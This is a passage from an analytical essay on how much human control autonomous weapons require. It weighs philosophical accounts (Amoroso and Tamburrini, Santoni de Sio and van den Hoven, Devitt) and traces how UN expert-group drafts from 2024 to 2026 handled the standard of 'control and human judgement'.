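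Amoroso and Tamburrini's alternative uses "if-then" rules. The "if" part covers what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works, and the "then" part sets a level on Noel Sharkey's scale. The strictest levels apply unless states agree internationally on an exception. The table shows the exceptions they suggest.

| Use of the weapon | Least human control |
|---|---|
| Any use that states have not agreed to except | A human chooses the target, possibly from a program's suggestions (levels 1 and 2) |
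| A planned attack on a target that humans have already identified | A human approves the strike after confirming that nothing has changed (level 3) |
| An attack on people, or on vehicles with people inside, in a place such as the high seas or a desert without civilians | A human approves each strike (level 3) |
| Defence against objects only, such as missiles | A human supervises and can veto (level 4) |

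They would treat a weapon's ability to loiter, learn or operate in a swarm as a reason for stricter control. They exclude unsupervised weapons (level 5) unless these operate in an area and period so limited that people can reliably trace the targeting decisions to human operators. They also want designers to make the reasons for a weapon's decisions clear to its users, and armies to train people in the weapon's limits.

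Under this model, case (a) is unacceptable. The hurried approval in (c) is at level 3, which is allowed only in the excepted uses, and even there the officer's single check would fall short of the quality of involvement the model requires. The border strip in (b) resembles Amoroso and Tamburrini's own example, a South Korean sentry gun, where they would want a human to approve each shot. An earlier version of the model, which they wrote for Sharkey's committee in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, permitted level 4 for weapons that defend sites or vehicles with people in them. Read literally, that could have covered a gun defending a border post against soldiers, but the later version permits only defence against objects.

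### What would change without dignity

Amoroso and Tamburrini could drop the moral agency role and keep most of their rules for today's weapons. For example, they justify the rule for deserts and the high seas by the fail-safe role, since a human needs to check whether anyone in the line of fire is wounded or surrendering. They justify the strict default mainly by how little anyone knows about the way these weapons will behave, and they would need no theory of dignity to defend it.

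They would, however, lose any reason to keep the rules the same as the weapons improve. If tests showed that a sentry gun recognised surrender better than its operators did, the fail-safe role would no longer require a human to approve each shot. If the gun committed no acts that would count as crimes, the accountability role would not require a human either. With a flawless weapon, only the moral agency role would remain, so the requirement for a human would depend entirely on dignity.

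Even then it doesn't clearly demand engagement-level authorization. Amoroso and Tamburrini take it to mean that people must be able to trace life-and-death decisions to human intentions, and they use the same test to excuse unsupervised weapons that are confined to a very small area and a very short time. The commander in case (b) intended to have armed soldiers shot in that strip on that night. It is unclear whether she thereby intended this man's death, just as it is unclear whether she considered it.

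The exceptions also depend on agreement between states, so the procedure is partly bargaining, though a state that proposes an exception would have to show that the lower level still fulfils all three roles. States that disagree about what dignity requires would also disagree about whether an exception met this test.

### Responding to reasons, and tracing the act to a person

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the Delft philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven approach control from theories of responsibility. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for what they do if their way of deciding responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose phobia keeps him indoors while a person in the street needs help fails the first condition, because he sees the reason to go out but can't act on it, and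 someone who has been brainwashed fails the second, because he acts on reasons that are not his. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both conditions to a whole arrangement of people, procedures and machines.

Their *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans and to the relevant facts around it. The test is what the system would have done if those reasons or facts had been different. Their example is a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It got the answers right, but it relied on the snow behind the wolves and would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A weapon could likewise have a perfect record and still fail the tracking condition if its correct results depended on irrelevant features.

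Their *tracing* condition requires at least one person who helped design or use the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, both what it can do and that others may rightly blame him for its effects. The idea comes from cases such as the drunk driver, who can't control the car when he crashes but is responsible because he chose to drink. The same person must meet both parts, so the condition fails if the programmers know the weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

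Scholars disagree about whether mission-level authorization gives humans enough control. Asaro holds that a human must decide on each attack close to the time it happens, but Mark Roorda holds that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance, but they doubt that commanders can yet meet the tracing condition. They cite Saxon's list of what a general would have to consider, which includes the weapon's accuracy, whether it can operate lawfully in that place, whether anyone could switch it off in time, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. They leave open the possibility that future highly autonomous weapons could meet both the tracking and tracing conditions.

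Suppose that in case (a) the two sides had agreed to a short truce so that the engineers could recover wounded men from under the bridge. Drones that could act only on an order to stop a battalion would kill the engineers anyway, and so fail the tracking condition. A more capable system might take the truce into account. The tracing condition requires that somebody was in a position to understand that "stop the battalion" could mean killing engineers. A commander who had seen the software target engineers in exercises would have been in that position. So a mission-level system could, in principle, meet both conditions.

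The two conditions don't set a level of authorization. The definition allows a killing to be traced to a designer rather than a commander, and designers don't authorize any particular use of force. Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee that the act was right either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, which is why she is guilty.

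Case (b) meets both conditions fairly easily if the commander understands the weapon. Case (c) is doubtful even though the officer approved the strike. If the program had wrongly proposed a male civilian, the officer's check that the target was male wouldn't have caught the error, so whether the strike responded to the facts depended entirely on the program. Unless the officer knew how the program chose people, someone else would have to meet the tracing condition.

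### Directives signed in advance

The drunk driver case suggests that an earlier choice can make someone responsible for what happens later. Devitt's 2023 chapter develops this idea into a procedure for weapons that people can't supervise as they operate, because the weapons are too numerous, too fast, or so slow that attention wanders. She models it on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments, such as tube feeding, they would refuse if they became unable to decide.

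A commander would prepare an "advance control directive" with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. They would run the system through simulated scenarios, slowing down the fast ones and speeding up the slow ones so that people could follow each decision. The signed document would set out the types of mission authorized, the conditions under which the system may operate, the risks the commander accepts, who is responsible for which functions, and the records the system must keep for later review. Devitt points out that people can feel responsible for things that happen long after they acted, as someone who plants a garden still feels responsible for the harvest six months later.

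She also borrows the conditions that make a patient's directive valid. A directive carries more weight if the patient was well informed and discussed it repeatedly with experts than if the patient made it after a single conversation. Likewise, a commander who received only the information that suited somebody's agenda wouldn't be fully responsible for what she signed.

Devitt acknowledges a wealth of evidence that advance care directives don't affect the outcomes that matter, largely because illness takes turns the patient didn't imagine. War is hardly more predictable, but she answers that a machine, unlike an illness, can be limited to functions for which planning works. She doesn't endorse any particular weapon, and her uncontroversial examples are modest, such as robots that look for trapped miners and a torpedo sent to disable a ship.

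She considers the objection that a commander, unlike a patient, doesn't put herself at risk, and replies that the commander risks legal liability and moral injury, the lasting distress of having done something wrong. A bigger difference is that a patient signs for her own body, which is why doctors defer to her, while a commander authorises the killing of other people. The medical analogy therefore can't show that signing makes a killing acceptable. It can show that a decision remains the signer's own when someone or something carries it out later, which is enough for a defence based on responsibility.

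Careful preparation would also change the kind of authorization the commander gave. If simulations in case (a) showed the drones killing engineers at a bridge and she then signed, she would have approved bridge engineers as a class of targets. If the drones did something that no simulation had shown, the directive wouldn't cover it, and she would be in the same position as without the preparation. A directive naturally suits case (b), and it could easily involve more human thought than the approval in case (c).

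### Whether these grounds do better than dignity

These grounds are vague too, but mostly in less damaging ways. The limits set by law or predictability vary with the circumstances and are not sharp, as the three-minute search shows. People can often settle disagreements about them by testing the weapon, measuring how fast an area changes, or agreeing on a tolerable risk. But no test could settle whether a commander who considered a class of soldiers had considered each of them.

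The legal ground and the tracking condition only partly avoid this problem. Lawyers who know all the facts of case (b) can still disagree about whether the commander made the legal judgement herself or delegated it to the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admit that people may accept the tracking condition and still disagree about whether a system meets it, because they disagree about which moral reasons, and whose, are relevant. A weapon that lawfully shoots a fleeing soldier meets the condition if only legal reasons count, but fails it if mercy is also a relevant reason. Part of the dispute over dignity therefore arises again when people apply the tracking condition.

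Law, responsibility and predictability all rule out the cleared mission as described, but none of them requires a human to approve every strike. They support requiring a human to authorize at least the class of targets, within limits that someone can justify for the place and time, and to approve individual strikes where civilians or surrendering soldiers may appear. This requirement is principled in the required sense because the reasons for it come from the three grounds themselves. It is also more definite than the minimum that dignity supports, which leaves open whether a commander may approve a class of people as targets at all.

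But the threshold moves as machines improve. Davidovic says that where safety is the concern, only empirical analysis should decide where the human goes. Such analysis might one day show that a human who intervenes after launch makes the results worse, and a defender of safety would then have to favor removing that human. Somebody would still have to choose the war, the place and the enemy, and would have prudent reasons to watch what the weapon did. People who believe that a flawless weapon would wrong an enemy soldier by killing him without a closer human decision need an account of what is owed to the soldier himself, because the law's protection of civilians, the need to punish crimes and the risk of surprise can't support that belief.

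## The level of human control that states have written down

Governments have less freedom than philosophers to set a threshold, because they have to agree on the wording. Between 2024 and 2026, the UN expert group on autonomous weapons met formally for 30 days, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a later preparatory meeting. The UN makes these transcripts by automatic speech recognition, so their wording is approximate. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a single draft. The group worked by consensus, so any of the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could block a sentence.

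### Control during the attack or before it

At an online meeting in May 2025, the chair asked delegations three questions. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, recorded the answers for Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation. The first question was whether humans must always directly control or oversee a weapon while it selects and engages targets for its use to comply with the law of war. The second was whether the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which the chair's draft now contained, meant that people could sometimes exercise both before the weapon picked a target. The third was which circumstances should determine how much control is necessary, and when.

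The answers affect whether the commander in case (b) can leave the gun on the border strip to work by itself all night. If control has to last through selection and engagement, she can't, but if control can come earlier, her decision that evening may be enough.

Germany, Australia, France and Brazil all said that the law does not always require direct control. Germany expected people to exercise most control before the weapon selects a target. Australia said that the law does not necessarily require human control at the moment of selection and engagement, and that the right amount depends on the circumstances and the type of weapon. France wanted people to exercise judgement and control when they program the system, set its rules of engagement and give it a mission limited in time, space and objectives. It also said that the operator must be able to monitor the system's reliability, and that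 some situations call for more direct control, such as the ability to switch the weapon off where feasible.

France's position would allow case (b), but it doesn't clearly exclude the cleared mission in case (a). "Specific objectives" could mean a class of targets, such as armed soldiers in the strip, or a purpose, such as stopping a battalion.

Human Rights Watch wanted control "at the time of attack, not long before". It argued that an off switch is useful only if the operator has enough time to use it, and that limits on a mission mean less the further ahead someone sets them. Its main reason was proportionality. The user has to judge whether the harm to civilians would be excessive, and can't do that hours earlier in a changing environment. This argument doesn't apply where there are no civilians. For such places, Human Rights Watch argued instead that a weapon built for empty areas is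 likely to spread or be misused elsewhere. That is a good reason to be careful about which weapons exist, but it doesn't show that the commander in case (b) did too little.

The ICRC thought that humans need to control a weapon's effects, but do not need direct physical control of the weapon at all times. By this test, gunners control a shell in flight if they know where it will land, and the user of a loitering weapon controls it only if she knows what it might hit. The timing of her decision matters only because her knowledge may go out of date.

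The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the chair's phrase. Russia called it subjective and said it had no general relation to international law. But Russia then listed ways to exercise control without directly operating the weapon: limits on the types of targets and on the duration, area and scale of use, as well as timely intervention and deactivation. France would have accepted nearly all of these. Russia disagreed with France mainly because it insisted that each state choose its own forms and methods of control.

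The United States objected that states understand the phrase differently, and that treating it as a single standard would leave even more room for different interpretations. It preferred to spell out the existing legal requirements and the measures that help armies meet them. Austria replied that states had made new law for new weapons before, as with cluster munitions, and that doing so was their job.

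### Judgement and control

South Africa's answer showed that the American objection had some merit. It treated judgement and control as separate responsibilities, one for "engaging a target" and the other for "authorising its use". Judgement means deciding when, how and under what conditions to use the weapon. Control relates to operating the weapon directly and keeps a human overseeing the whole targeting process. On this account, the commander in case (b) exercises judgement when she launches the weapon, but nobody exercises control unless someone watches what it does.

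Australia also distinguished judgement from control, but it counted testing the weapon and setting its parameters as control measures. Judgement covered commanders' decisions, including the decision to use a particular weapon in a particular operation. A commander could meet both requirements before launch. South Africa and Australia could therefore both promise "human judgement and control" and run the same border strip differently, one with a person at the screen and the other without. South Korea suggested adding a footnote or a one-page note to explain the phrase.

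The wording the United States prefers is no more definite. The Defense Department issued its directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Both versions require weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but neither defines what is appropriate. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that at the expert group's session in March 2026 the American delegation again refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". An officer who approves a strike after 20 seconds may be acting in good faith but is probably not taking care.

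Varella also gives the reported terms of a 2026 contract under which the American military uses OpenAI's models. The military cannot let the models direct autonomous weapons on their own where the law, regulations or the department's own policy "requires human control". If the department's policy requires judgement rather than control, and does not say how much, the clause may exclude very little.

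### The draft of December 2025

The chair's draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) (the initials stand for the expert group and its subject), recorded formulations on which the group had provisionally found consensus. Under its main provision, context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that autonomous weapons comply with international law. States "should" ensure this by several measures:

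- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations, with "due regard for ethical considerations"
- effects that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control, including through limits on the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that the weapon can undertake by itself
- mission parameters that the system cannot significantly change without a human, for example through machine learning during the operation
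- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself, or both
- a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects.

None of these measures contains a number, and the ICRC confirmed to the group in September 2026 that they set no maximum area or time. A commander could limit a search to a month and a whole province and still comply, provided she could adequately anticipate the effects. This condition reflects the argument from predictability, and the draft left each army to decide how much prediction is adequate.

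The measure on deactivation matters to those who think dignity requires a chance of mercy or a human who can refuse. But the draft accepted self-destruction as an alternative, so nobody had to be able to stop the weapon. A Harpy-like weapon that destroyed itself after nine hours would comply, although nobody could have spared anyone during that time.

An army that followed the draft could hardly allow case (a), since it couldn't limit the types of targets if the software chose them. It could allow case (e), the radar and its crew, and probably case (b). Read literally, a restriction to "military objects" rules out a gun that shoots soldiers. But the ICRC kept pressing for a separate ban on weapons that target people, so it evidently did not think the restriction was enough.

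The draft did not cover the hurried approval in case (c), because a human approves the target. Its instruction that states prevent and mitigate automation bias, the problem in case (c), applied only to autonomous weapons.

### The line between a class and a specific target

According to the December draft, a weapon still counts as autonomous if the human operator's only role was to set the parameters of its targets. The commander in case (b), who approved "armed soldiers in this strip tonight", has therefore launched an autonomous weapon, however carefully she defined the class of targets.

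In September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript of the final day, the chair put on record that a weapon falls outside the category if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined a specific group of targets, such as a formation they have identified. The weapon stays in the category if they have determined only a class of targets and the system works out which objects to engage. This is nearly the difference between ordering an attack on "those tanks" and ordering one on "tanks in that box".

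Diplomats can thus distinguish class-level from engagement-level authorization in wording that nobody vetoes. But they used the distinction to decide which weapons their rules cover, not which killings are acceptable.

The named person in case (d) is a harder case. At one stage the draft also made the exclusion depend on the moment of engagement. In another United Nations transcript, a delegation objected that the essential question is who determines the target, because a human who does so has already made the critical judgement. The chair's account on the final day mentioned only who determined the targets. On that test, officers who load one man's description into a loitering weapon are not using an autonomous weapon, even if it strikes two weeks later. Case (d) would then escape the rules along with case (c), although the officers in (d) weighed their victim's death for days and the officer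 in (c) hardly weighed it at all. The weapon in (d) might still count as autonomous if it could also search for targets by type, because the chair stressed that capability is what matters.

### What changed by September 2026

In the final week the chair replaced "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement". In the United Nations' transcript of the debate, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase suggested ongoing human control over the weapon. In its view, people can exercise judgement through the system's design, its operational parameters, the planning of the mission and the decision to activate it. The United Kingdom added that human mechanisms are only one part of the control that may be necessary. With the new wording, a timer that disables the weapon could count as control. Human Rights Watch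 saw this risk and, in its statement of 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), urged the group to attach the word "human" to both judgement and control.

Delegations also discussed a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". This was the closest they came that week to the view of Shany and Shereshevsky that a human must be able to refuse each engagement. Singapore objected that the proposal seemed to require constant human control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy, and that nobody could meaningfully intervene in an air defence system when missiles arrive within seconds. That example supports an exception for defence against missiles, such as Amoroso and Tamburrini propose, but it doesn't show that an army would be unable to recall a weapon that searches for hours. Being able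 to stop a weapon is also different from constantly controlling it.

The group also disagreed about whether its list of measures was binding. The ICRC said that all of the measures were necessary, even if the details varied, and that diluting them further would make them meaningless. Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. Bangladesh worried that a reference to people exercising control "directly or indirectly" would allow human involvement to become merely remote or procedural.

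The group adopted its final report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September, officially still the 4th because the chair had stopped the clock. Human Rights Watch credited the report with affirming that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, but called it "significantly watered down" and blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for insisting on changes. Austria complained that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. The table compares the December draft with what happened to it.

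| Subject | December 2025 draft | What happened by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The standard | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Became control and human judgement |
| Body of law | International law, in particular the law of war | Narrowed to the law that applies in armed conflict |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Still in the July draft, but cut from the final report |
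| Weapons that armies cannot use lawfully | States shall not make, stockpile or transfer them, with narrow exceptions | The chair removed the provision on 3 September |
| Types of target | Use only against military objects | Absent from the July draft |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Not mentioned | In the July draft, but cut from the final report |

The loss of predictability matters because predictability gave the most definite reasons to limit where and for how long a weapon may search. By the chair's account, the remaining requirement is that people can understand how the weapons will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

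States began to limit the meaning of the report before they adopted it. Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It added that a weapon may perform autonomous functions, for purposes including self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human has already authorized. At the preparatory meeting a week later, Russia repeated that states should decide the specific forms and methods of control for themselves.

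Delegations that wanted more treated the report as a starting point. Norway told the group that the chair had found "a razor-thin landing zone" and that the text hardly reflected its ambitions, according to a United Nations transcript of 3 September. Switzerland called the draft a minimum that same day, before the last cuts were made, according to another United Nations transcript.

### The mandate of November 2026

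The parties to the Convention met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. By then a majority of them wanted to negotiate a binding treaty. Human Rights Watch had counted 76 supporting states in September, 70 of them parties. But the conference also needed consensus, and on 21 November it agreed to something short of treaty negotiations.

The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate, and pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the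 month before.

According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which draws on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop". The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. As these accounts describe it, the mandate does not settle how much a human must do before a weapon fires.

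### Why states agreed on no fixed level

The absence of a fixed level from these texts tells us little about whether a principled one exists unless we also know why delegations left it out. Under a consensus rule, any single party can keep a provision out of the text. If 127 governments agreed on a well-founded level and one objected, the final report would probably still omit it.

Several states gave reasons why the required level of human control depends on context. In May 2025, Ireland listed factors that should affect the amount and timing of control. It said that weapons on the open sea, where there are few civilians, might require less direct control than weapons in a city. It also said that targets that are hard to tell apart require more human judgement, and that a system's reliability matters. Brazil gave a similar list. These delegations think that the same aim, compliance with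 the law, requires different levels of control in different places, which is compatible with a principled threshold for each kind of use.

Human Rights Watch rejected this order of reasoning, arguing that the level of human control should determine whether a context is appropriate, "not the other way around". An army that follows Ireland's approach concludes that it needs less control in the desert, while one that follows Human Rights Watch first asks whether a human can control the weapon at the time of attack, and uses it only if so. The two approaches lead to different but reasonably definite verdicts on an unsupervised gun in an empty strip. This is a disagreement between principles, and showing that one principle is better would resolve it.

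The chair's phrase is worse because it does not fully determine what meets the standard, although each government that uses it may have a definite view. South Africa and Australia both used "judgement and control", but they could agree on every fact about the strip and still disagree about whether its commander had met the standard. Changing the order of the words did not help, and probably made the problem worse by letting states count more things as control.

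However, France, Russia and the ICRC each proposed limits on roughly the same things, though they disagree about almost everything else in these talks. Agreement between parties with opposed interests may mean there are good reasons for the limits, in this case law and predictability. But the ICRC gave another explanation when it told the group that the measures reflect existing military practice, since armies easily agree to what they already do, particularly when nobody sets numerical limits.

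### What the loss of the ethical clause shows

Supporters of a purely legal standard might see the removal of "ethical considerations" as evidence for their view. If 128 states can describe human control without mentioning ethics, perhaps dignity isn't needed to justify it.

The history of the clause doesn't support this. It was still in the draft in the final week, and it disappeared in a text that Russia and the United States had insisted on weakening. Opponents of a clause may think it is false or not want to be bound by it. Besides, the Convention is a treaty on the laws of war, so its members were always more likely to agree on legal than moral language.

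Keeping the clause would have done little for dignity anyway. It did not mention dignity and asked only for "due regard" within the chain of command. Both a commander who thought about the ethics of killing before she launched the border gun and an officer who approved strikes one at a time could have claimed to meet it, so it would not have settled the choice between those two levels of control.

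Its removal does show that states can agree on limits to autonomous weapons for reasons of law alone. As the chair and Human Rights Watch describe the final report, the purpose of human judgement and control is to ensure compliance with the law. On that description, the report gives no further reason to involve a human in using a weapon that would always comply.

The Convention's preamble, which the December draft repeated, places both civilians and combatants under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers. Lawyers have disputed for more than a century whether such language creates duties by itself, and it is no more precise than "dignity". But because it mentions combatants, a government that thinks something is owed to the soldier in case (b) could cite it as a further moral reason while the expert group develops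 the new instrument over the next two years.
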